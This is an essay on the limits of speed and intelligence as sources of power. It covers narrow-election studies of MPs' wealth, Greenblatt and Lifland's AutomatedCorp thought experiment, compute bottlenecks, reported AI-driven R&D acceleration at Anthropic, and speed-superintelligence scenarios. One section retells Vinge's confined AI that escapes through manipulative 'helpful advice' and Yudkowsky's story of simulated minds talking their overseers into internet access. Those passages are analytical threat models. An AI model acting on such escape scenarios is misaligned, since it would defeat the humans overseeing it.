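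This evidence doesn't show what a very large increase in speed would do. Healthy adults of the same age mostly differ in reaction time by a factor of about two, and nobody reacts a thousand times faster than another person.

### Elections decided by a few votes

The ideal way to measure what holding office adds would be to give it at random to some of a group of equally able people. Very close elections come near to this. If a candidate wins by 20 votes out of 40,000, rain in one part of town or a late bus could have reversed the result, so there is little reason to expect the winner to be cleverer, richer or better connected than the loser. Across many such contests, winners and losers should be alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded.

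In *MPs for Sale?*, Eggers and Hainmueller (2009) applied this idea to 165 winning and 262 losing Conservative and Labour candidates who first ran in competitive races for the British House of Commons between 1950 and 1970. They used public estate records to find each candidate's wealth at death, which captures money that politicians made after leaving office as well as during it.

There were too few near-ties to compare those candidates alone. Eggers and Hainmueller instead plotted wealth against the margin of victory or defeat, fitted one curve to the winners and another to the losers, and measured the jump between the curves at a margin of zero. If wealth at death is $Y$ and the winning margin is $Z$, the effect of office is

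$$\tau = \lim_{z \downarrow 0} E[Y \mid Z=z] \; - \; \lim_{z \uparrow 0} E[Y \mid Z=z]$$

The first term is the average wealth of candidates who only just won, and the second is the average for those who only just lost.

Conservative candidates who narrowly won died with about £546,000 in 2007 prices, while those who narrowly lost died with about £298,000. Winning therefore raised their wealth by an estimated 83%, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 212%. For Labour candidates, the estimate was an 18% fall, but the uncertainty range includes no effect and a moderate gain.

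Several checks support the Conservative result. Narrow winners and losers were similar in age, occupation and education, except on one of the many traits tested, and chance could easily produce one such difference. Wealth did not jump clearly at other margins, such as between candidates who won by five percentage points and those who won by slightly less. Eggers and Hainmueller also matched winners with losers of similar background, without relying on close races, and got estimates between 71% and 155% for Conservatives.

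Company directorships explain more of the gain than the official salary, which was modest compared with what many Conservative candidates earned before politics. Winning a seat more than tripled a Conservative's chance of later becoming a director of a publicly traded company. Four months after resigning as Chancellor of the Exchequer, for example, Nigel Lawson joined the board of Barclays Bank at about four times his pay as a member of parliament (MP). Companies valued MPs for their connections and their knowledge of government.

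Labour MPs also gained connections and knowledge, but found fewer buyers for them. Trade unions funded much of the Labour Party and sponsored more than 40% of its MPs between 1945 and 1975. Eggers and Hainmueller suggest that the unions used this position to secure MPs' loyalty without having to bid for each one. Conservative MPs had no such dominant sponsor and could work for several companies. This explanation fits the facts, but the election results don't test it directly, because candidates weren't randomly assigned to parties.

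The study is the cleanest evidence here that access can matter while ability stays nearly fixed. It doesn't show that access matters more than ability in general, because a seat in parliament is a large change in position, while people in the income studies differ in ability by ordinary amounts. MPs also learn things in office, so part of the gain may be skill they could not have acquired without the seat. Wealth also may not measure what many candidates wanted most. A Labour candidate who lost by 20 votes in 1959 might die as rich as the winner, but could not vote on any law in that parliament.

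### The average ability of a country

Mental ability may matter more to groups than to the individuals in them. In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones argues that a nation's average IQ matters much more for a person's income than that person's own IQ does. He estimates that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% more pay for an individual, but that one extra point in a country's average goes with about 6% more income per person.

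Teamwork could produce such a difference. Suppose a product needs ten steps and one mistake ruins it. If each worker gets a step right 90% of the time, 35% of the products are good. At 95%, 60% are good. One careful worker in a careless team adds little, because somebody else will probably spoil the product. Jones also argues that people with higher scores save more, cooperate more readily and vote for better policies, and that everyone around them benefits.

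The data on national averages are poor. Much of the early work used a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who had test results for 81 countries and guessed the averages of another 104 from those of neighbouring countries. Some of the results came from small or unrepresentative groups. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that Lynn had left out many African samples with higher scores, without a consistent rule. The tests also may not measure the same thing where people have little schooling or have never seen such questions. International school tests, which Jones also uses, are better, but they partly measure the quality of schools.

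Prosperity can also raise scores, and part of the 6% may reflect this. Scores in many rich countries rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, probably because of better schooling, health and nutrition. Institutions also affect national income. North and South Korea began with one population, but South Koreans now earn more than ten times as much per person. Strenze suggests that a society also gains from putting its ablest people in the jobs where ability counts most, which depends on who has access to those jobs. The argument about teamwork is plausible, but the national figures are too weak to show how large the effect is.

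### Much larger differences in ability

It would be a mistake to conclude from these weak correlations that a far more intelligent AI would be only slightly more powerful. A correlation depends on how much people differ. Let $b$ be how much success rises with each unit of ability, $\sigma$ the spread of ability, and $\tau$ the spread in success that comes from everything else, such as luck, family and office. Then

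$$r = \frac{b\sigma}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

The correlation among people is $r = 0.20$. Making the spread of ability ten times wider would raise it to 0.90, even if each unit of ability had no more effect than before. Luck and family would affect outcomes as much as they do now, but their effects would be small compared with those of the differences in ability.

If the same straight line held, someone ten standard deviations above average in intelligence, which is probably beyond anyone who has ever lived, would have an expected income only about two standard deviations above average, or roughly in the top 2%. No one knows whether the line stays straight that far out. The Swedish wage data and the Finnish data bend in opposite directions. An intelligence score is also only a ranking among people, so it isn't clear what ten standard deviations would mean for a machine.

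People who expect intelligence to bring great power, such as Bostrom, often compare humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Luck and social connections have not helped any chimpanzee overcome the difference in intelligence, and the species' survival depends largely on what people do with its forests.

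But humans and chimpanzees differ in more than individual intelligence. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but the children did much better on social tasks, especially learning a solution by watching somebody else. Human adults differ from chimpanzees far more than toddlers do, partly because the adults have spent years learning what others already know.

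Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with early humans also suggests that much of humanity's power comes from accumulated knowledge. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and 12,000 years ago it probably numbered only a few million. The population has since grown more than a thousandfold, although human brains have not become larger.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses stranded explorers to show how little intelligence can do without this inheritance. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers learned to eat nardoo, a fern whose spore cases the Yandruwandha made into flour, but probably skipped steps that made it safe. They ate plenty of it but grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

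This weakens the inference from chimpanzees to AI without removing it. A modest change in the brain may have allowed knowledge to build up in the first place, and some further change might have an equally large effect. Unlike Burke and Wills, an AI would also start out trained on much of what people have written down. It would still lack unwritten knowledge and the farms, factories and laboratories that people built over centuries. It would have to discover anything new for itself, and thinking can speed up discovery in mathematics far more than learning which plants are safe to eat.

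## A research company whose staff think fifty times faster

An AI researcher can think of a better way to train a model, but has to train one to find out whether the idea works. So it isn't obvious how much an AI company would gain if its researchers thought far faster but had no more computers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland (2025) consider the reverse case and ask how much a company would lose if its researchers had far less time.

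### Three companies with equal computing

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies that try to improve AI algorithms. They measure computing in H100-years, the amount of computing that one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, does in a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median for a leading AI company | mostly typical tech workers, some of the best | level of the world's 100 best |
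| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp stands for the same company after AI has taken over all its research. Its 200,000 AI researchers each work 50 times as fast as a person, so each does fifty years of work in one calendar year, using the same 10 million chips as NormalCorp.

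Greenblatt and Lifland therefore tell readers to ignore any benefit from having fifty years to run the computers. AutomatedCorp could in theory spend five years training a model on 50,000 chips, but in practice it would have to do the same training on 2.5 million chips in about five weeks.

The factor of 50 comes only partly from faster thought. It also includes a factor of three for working day and night and some gain from better coordination. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that running the AI researchers takes a fifth of the company's computing power, or about ten H100s for each researcher.

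### Why a slow company might tell us about a fast one

SlowCorp seems badly handicapped because NormalCorp has fifty times as long, five times as many people and some better researchers. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If so, these advantages together multiply progress by at least ten.

AutomatedCorp's staff have fifty times as long as NormalCorp's, the same increase as in the previous step, but this time there are also fifty times as many of them. Each extra person adds less than the one before, because staff duplicate each other's work and must keep each other informed. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by using a smaller exponent in the second step, which makes the gain from extra staff about the same in both ($5^{0.7} \approx 3.1$ in the first and $50^{0.3} \approx 3.2$ in the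 second). They conclude that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of twenty.

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think fifty times slower than people but have as many chips. To the aliens, a human company would look like AutomatedCorp, and they might also argue that faster researchers would hardly help because computing was the real limit. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that we should expect a gain like the one the aliens would get from thinking at our speed, unless we know something specific about our own position. The comparison is mainly a test of consistency, because anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why time and staff stop mattering at roughly the amount that human companies happen to have.

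They accept that the two steps differ in some ways. People take time to get started on a project, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. A company may also depend on a few brilliant researchers, whom SlowCorp loses. AutomatedCorp gains far more people as good as NormalCorp's best, but no one better.

A more serious objection is that today's research methods suit today's mix of people and chips. One reader pointed out that nobody at SlowCorp would know what to do with 625,000 H100s per researcher, and that the company could not finish an ordinary large training run in a week. But if people had always had so little time and so many chips, they would have developed different methods, such as automatic searches over thousands of settings. SlowCorp would then do much better, though the reader could not guess how much.

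This weakens the tenfold estimate, because part of SlowCorp's loss comes from a sudden change rather than from a shortage of thought. AutomatedCorp would also face a sudden change, but in the opposite direction. It has one H100-year for each year of a researcher's work, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500, though its staff would have plenty of time to work out new methods.

### Waiting for experiments

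Faster researchers still have to wait for results. If an experiment takes twelve hours, a researcher who thinks fifty times faster experiences the wait as 25 days. A three-month training run would feel like more than twelve years.

Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. The table assumes that thinking becomes 50 times faster while experiments take as long as before.

| Share of the work that is waiting | Speed-up of the whole | Limit if thought took no time |
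|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.96 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.8 | 4 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 3% | 20 | 33 |
| 1% | 34 | 100 |

For a tenfold speed-up, waiting can take up no more than about 8% of the work. For a twentyfold speed-up, which is Greenblatt's best guess, the limit is about 3%.

These figures assume that the company keeps running the same experiments, which it probably wouldn't do with so much time to think. Its researchers could check every line of code before a run, choose more informative experiments, and stop the hopeless ones early. If waiting for experiments originally took half the company's time, then going ten times faster would require cutting the experiment time per discovery to less than a fifth, which would be hard but not obviously impossible.

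The research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* The researchers expected gains of this kind from better designs and fewer subtle bugs. They also said that most of the cost of a small experiment is the time spent coding it, so faster staff could run many more of them. They were less sure that many small experiments could replace a large one, because some new algorithms work at one scale but not at another.

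A company can also run several experiments at once, so a researcher need not sit idle while one finishes. But AutomatedCorp has no more chips than NormalCorp. Once all its chips are in use, starting another experiment means delaying or shrinking one already running.

### Running short of ideas

Researchers may also use up the easy ideas. Suppose that each doubling of an algorithm's efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, and that NormalCorp achieves the first doubling in a year. A company that did twenty times as much research in that year would achieve about 4.4 doublings, rather than 20. NormalCorp would still need twenty years to achieve as much without hiring more researchers.

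Better algorithms could offset the growing difficulty of research, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. Suppose each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research the AIs can do in a given time. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before, it takes the same time. If it needs only one and a half times as much, it takes three-quarters of the time, and progress keeps accelerating.

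Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds the accelerating case more likely, because AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. It says the fixed supply of computing for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model could prevent the acceleration. Greenblatt and Lifland also accept that an early speed-up might fade as ideas became harder to find. But if AI research went more than twenty times faster, they would expect at least three years of overall AI progress within one year.

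### Can thought replace experiments?

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that computing power is a strict bottleneck, because AI researchers have made progress with very different amounts of it. By their count, the computing power available for research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025. In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a reader objected that the relevant quantity is the number of experiments researchers can run near the size of the largest models of the time. The largest models grew too, so this number may hardly have changed. The reader asked whether anyone could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on something as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

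Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could build smaller models. Training with a thousandth of the computing power would set it back the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but would let it run many experiments at nearly full size. The reader thought this strategy was plausible.

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, $\sigma$ is 2. If they don't change the mix at all, $\sigma$ is 0, as with a recipe that always needs one egg per cup of flour. A common formula for research effort is

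$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is computing for research, $L$ is researchers' labour and $\gamma$ is the weight on computing. (When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^\gamma L^{1-\gamma}$.) With equal weights and no extra computing, more labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| σ | 50 times the labour | 2,500 times the labour |
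|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 2.58 | 19 | about 800 |

The right-hand column is closer to AutomatedCorp, which has fifty times the staff and fifty times the speed, though the table ignores duplicated work. The 1.96 from the bottleneck table appears again because Amdahl's law is the same formula with $\sigma = 0.5$. When $\sigma$ is below 1, computing sets a ceiling that extra labour cannot raise, but there is no such ceiling when $\sigma$ is above 1.

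Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they compared computing per employee with the cost of an employee relative to the cost of computing, using 27 observations in total.

Counting computing in the ordinary way, as arithmetic operations, gave an estimate of 2.58, which means thought can easily replace computing. Chips had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had bought so much more computing that staff's share of their spending fell.

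They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments. The result changed because the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Each experiment therefore became more expensive relative to staff, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments.

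Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing spent on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. Their data on wages and chips also involved a lot of guesswork. Still, allowing for the size of the largest models completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right measure.

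In Whitfill and Wu's model, $\sigma$ largely determines whether AI could keep improving itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If $\sigma$ is above 1, it could, as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If $\sigma$ is below 1, it could only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

Later economic work hasn't settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as bottlenecks, any of which can limit progress on its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over tasks from human researchers, but deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for experiments. The most informative study would probably be one in which a company gave similar teams different amounts of computing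 and AI help and compared what they discovered.

### More code at Anthropic

AI companies have since begun to resemble AutomatedCorp a little. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic now writes as much code in a year as it would have written in eight years at its 2024 pace. The company says this almost certainly overstates its gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code rather than their value. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, the company's AI, Claude, made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but without AI the company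 would probably have put up with the errors.

Before code improves a model, somebody also has to review it, use it in an experiment and interpret the result. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

Claude's share of the research is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's research and development AI does. The index rates AI involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy). It uses internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* says that "leads" means Claude can complete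 most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The share of tasks that Claude leads rose quickly, from under 1% to 26% in six months, but that share doesn't measure how much research sped up. The company may gain a lot if those tasks used to hold everyone up, but little if everyone still has to wait for the other three-quarters.

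Claude does best when it can test its ideas quickly. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Each test is short, and the score is the program's speed. Claude Opus 4 sped the program up threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But their result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, the problem Greenblatt's reader had raised about small experiments.

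### How much faster did the models improve?

A better measure of pace is how quickly the company's models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks in autumn 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

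Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the staff's own ratings very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

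The gap between 12 and 1.9 would fit Amdahl's law if AI sped up only about half of the work. But model scores also improve because companies train larger models, and AI assistance may not speed that up. Suppose half of Anthropic's normal progress came from larger training runs, which kept growing at their old rate. The other half would then have to go 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.9 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland's factor of twenty covers only algorithmic progress, so it is fairer to compare it with a figure like 2.8.

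Both figures are far below ten, but Anthropic is far from being AutomatedCorp. Its human staff still choose most of the problems and judge the results. In 129 cases where researchers had gone off course, Mythos Preview's suggested next step was better than the human's 64% of the time. Where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. AutomatedCorp's researchers, by contrast, are all as good as the best people in the world.

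Even so, research has sped up more than some well-informed people expected. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later said the public version of Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

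METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The benchmarks also use tasks that are easy to mark, which may exaggerate the improvement. If the pace rises well above its present level, it will become hard to defend the view that half of all AI research is unavoidable waiting.

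### Growing piles of untested ideas

Research outside AI companies may run into the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

If AI saves a scientist seven hours of a 40-hour week, the scientist could do about 21% more work in the same time, provided nothing else held the work up. When ideas come faster than anyone can test them, part of the gain goes into a backlog of untested ideas.

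Research can get faster even as its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and tests eight, so its backlog grows by two. With AI, it has twenty ideas a month and tests twelve. The backlog now grows by eight a month, even though the laboratory tests 50% more ideas. The new ideas may be worse on average, or better if AI helps scientists rank them before testing.

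In AI research, the people who allocate a company's chips decide which ideas get tested. Two hundred thousand fast researchers could write excellent proposals, but they would still have to share the same computers to test them. The owners could also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to do so in September 2026, and the company had said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

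## A very fast mind confined to a computer

Greenblatt and Lifland's fast researchers ran short of chips, a limit that older thought experiments ignore. Those experiments imagine a mind that thinks thousands or millions of times faster than people but can interact with the world only through a computer. Nothing like it exists, since today's leading models write only about 25 to 40 times faster than a typist. But the extreme case makes the limits of speed easier to see.

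### A teacup, a dog and a message from the stars

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints a passage from *Superintelligence* in which an emulation 10,000 times faster than a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend drops a teacup, the emulation can watch it fall for "several hours", order a new one, read a couple of papers and take a nap. That slightly overstates the time, since a cup that falls one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes for the emulation. The emulation still can't catch the cup, and next-day delivery of the new one would feel like 27 years. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that such a mind might partly cope with a slow world by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world.

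The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that nobody could safely confine a superhuman AI. He asks readers to imagine being shut in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Five years of the prisoner's thought would take less than three minutes of the masters' time.

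Vinge calls this kind of speedup "weak superhumanity" and expects better minds to matter more than faster ones. He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, that would take about nine hours. The prisoner in the house, by contrast, starts with human skill and already knows how to talk to people.

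Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* increases its characters' skill as well as their speed. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a picture of about four million bits. Another picture follows every ten years. By the fifth picture, physicists can predict almost exactly what it will show. People eventually realise that their universe is a simulation, and that the aliens who run it are slow and not very bright. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access, then get others to do physical work for them until they have machines of their own in the aliens' world. This takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the aliens, so the people think roughly 60 billion times faster than the aliens.

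Getting internet access takes about half an hour of those three days. People on Earth solve one of the hardest scientific problems in about a century, which is a twentieth of a second for the aliens. The people on Earth presumably spend most of the three days waiting for alien laboratories, deliveries and a hired helper.

### Ten thousand times faster

To find how long something lasts for a fast mind, one multiplies the outside time by the speed-up. For a mind 10,000 times faster than a person:

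| Event | Outside time | Time for the mind |
|---|---|---|
| A signal crosses the Atlantic and returns | 0.07 seconds | 12 minutes |
| A person reads a 100-word message | 25 seconds | 3 days |
| An hour passes | 1 hour | 417 days |
| A technician works a shift | 8 hours | 9 years |
| A cell culture grows | 1 week | 192 years |
| A drug trial runs | 3 years | 30,000 years |

The mind doesn't have to sit through these waits, because software can pause itself, and most of the people in Yudkowsky's story spend the wait frozen. Its progress toward its goals depends on how much it gets done per outside year. Suppose a biologist grows a culture for a week, spends a week interpreting it, and then starts the next, getting through 26 cultures a year. The fast mind does the week of interpretation in a minute and gets through 52. Thinking 10,000 times faster makes it only twice as fast at biology, unless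 it finds a better way to use each culture.

### A proof that needed no laboratory

Mathematicians can write and check a proof entirely on a computer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. If so, the prime numbers follow a much more regular pattern than they seem to. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the day after its release.

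Human guidance clearly mattered. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. The method uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, each applied to the result of the last, and that Claude supplied the number needed. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints a news report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

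But Claude did more than carry out Alpöge's ideas quickly. In the announcement, which Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he guided them to the right situation and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. This points to skill, but speed must have helped too, since a person writing 1,000 lines of Lean a day would need 47 years to write out the proof.

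Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much each contributed. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computing he used.

An earlier attempt suggests what Claude could do without an expert. According to Anthropic, in August an employee who is not a mathematician told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. The employee told it to try again and sent encouragement, and about 60 copies then worked for a day and a half. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. Alpöge's guidance may explain much of the difference between this result and the full proof, but he also worked with Claude for six weeks and may have used a better model.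 In October OpenAI had also proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, which Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls an important stepping stone.

Another project shows more clearly what copies contributed. Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, into 13 million lines of Lean. People had expected this to take years, but Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would have taken a single agent three years at 63 tokens a second, the rate that Artificial Analysis measured for a comparable model. Early attempts also failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the agents succeeded only after moving to a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which.

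Spending more on computing can also produce a result quickly. On 1 September, OpenAI began using a powerful model and millions of dollars of computing on a set of famous problems, after rumours that Anthropic was about to solve one. A week later it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Alpöge and a colleague had been working on that problem for a year. In October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

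Even in mathematics, some goals depend on slower people. Claude's attempt to write out the Riemann proof in words ran to 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called unreadable. Mathematicians know the hypothesis is true, but few could say why. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof, but the proof must first be published. Then at least two years must pass, which a mind 10,000 times faster than a human's would experience as 20,000, and mathematicians must generally accept the proof.

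### Fewer and better experiments

After the proof came out, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should generalise to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". In biology and engineering, many tests are definite but slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed what this means for AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary, lists the five limits he describes:

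- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are too complex to predict well.
- People may resist a change, or have to take part in it.
- Physical laws rule some things out.

These limits apply to what Amodei calls "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but he expects it to find more and more ways around them, except for physical laws, which are absolute.

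Amodei still expects very fast progress. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, summarises his forecast as 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade, which at the top of the range is a tenfold speed-up. If the AI thinks 100 times faster than people, Amdahl's law implies that about 9% of the original time was unavoidable waiting. If the AI thought 10,000 times faster and the waiting stayed the same, the speed-up would rise only from 10 to 11 times. Halving the waiting would increase it far more.

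Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough mind would do just that. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to their book, they accept that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster, but argue that it could find answers in old data, replace slow tests with quick ones, and run many tests at once even if the combined results were hard to interpret.

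Designing an experiment well can greatly shorten the wait for an answer. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 plant extracts turns a dye blue, and the reaction takes a week. Someone with one dish who tests the extracts one at a time may need 19 years. Someone who tests a mixture of half the extracts, then keeps halving whichever group contains the right one, needs ten weeks. With ten dishes, a tester can find it in one week by numbering the extracts from 1 to 1,000 in binary, which takes ten digits, and assigning a dish to each digit. Each dish gets every extract that has a 1 in that position, so the dishes that turn blue show which digits of the right extract's number are 1.

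The time saved came from skill rather than speed, since people worked out this kind of test without centuries of extra thinking time. The method also needs ten dishes instead of one, and it fails if the extracts interfere with each other. Further thought could not get the answer in less than a week without a faster reaction.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the Human Genome Project as a real example of people shortening slow work. It was meant to take 15 years, but it finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods and equipment. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years. Even with these improvements, the project took 13 years.

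Their other main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. They write that eight years passed before it was tested on new data, at the solar eclipse of 1919. (Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so four years is closer.) They argue that the delay did no harm, because the theory already explained a known oddity in the orbit of Mercury. This is a good example of getting more out of old data by thinking, though astronomers had spent generations collecting that data.

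In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky goes further and suggests that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He adds that it might still prefer Newton's theory. It probably should, because Newton's equations are simpler and predict the fall just as well at any precision a webcam could achieve. Choosing between the theories requires measuring something for which their predictions differ.

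Some readers of Amodei's essay thought he was too cautious. One couldn't see how anybody could be confident that a bottleneck would remain after far more intellectual work than humanity has ever put into any topic. Another expected human-like robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. Both sides agree that some waiting will remain but disagree about how much. The amount probably varies a lot between fields. An engineer can often test a part in a day by straining it harder than normal use would. A drug meant to prevent dementia over twenty years is harder to test quickly, because a substitute test is trustworthy only if earlier, slower studies have shown that it predicts the disease.

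Amodei also assumes an AI that respects the law, including the rules for clinical trials. Those rules would hold back a lawless AI only while people enforced them.

### What an isolated mind can't practise

Reed argues that automating AI research inside a datacentre would not quickly produce an AI that is better than people at everything. In Reed's view, skill comes from practice, and most practice needs the outside world. The internet is full of advice about raising money or negotiating but has few records of the steps people took. Reed compares training on such text to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the written code is the work.

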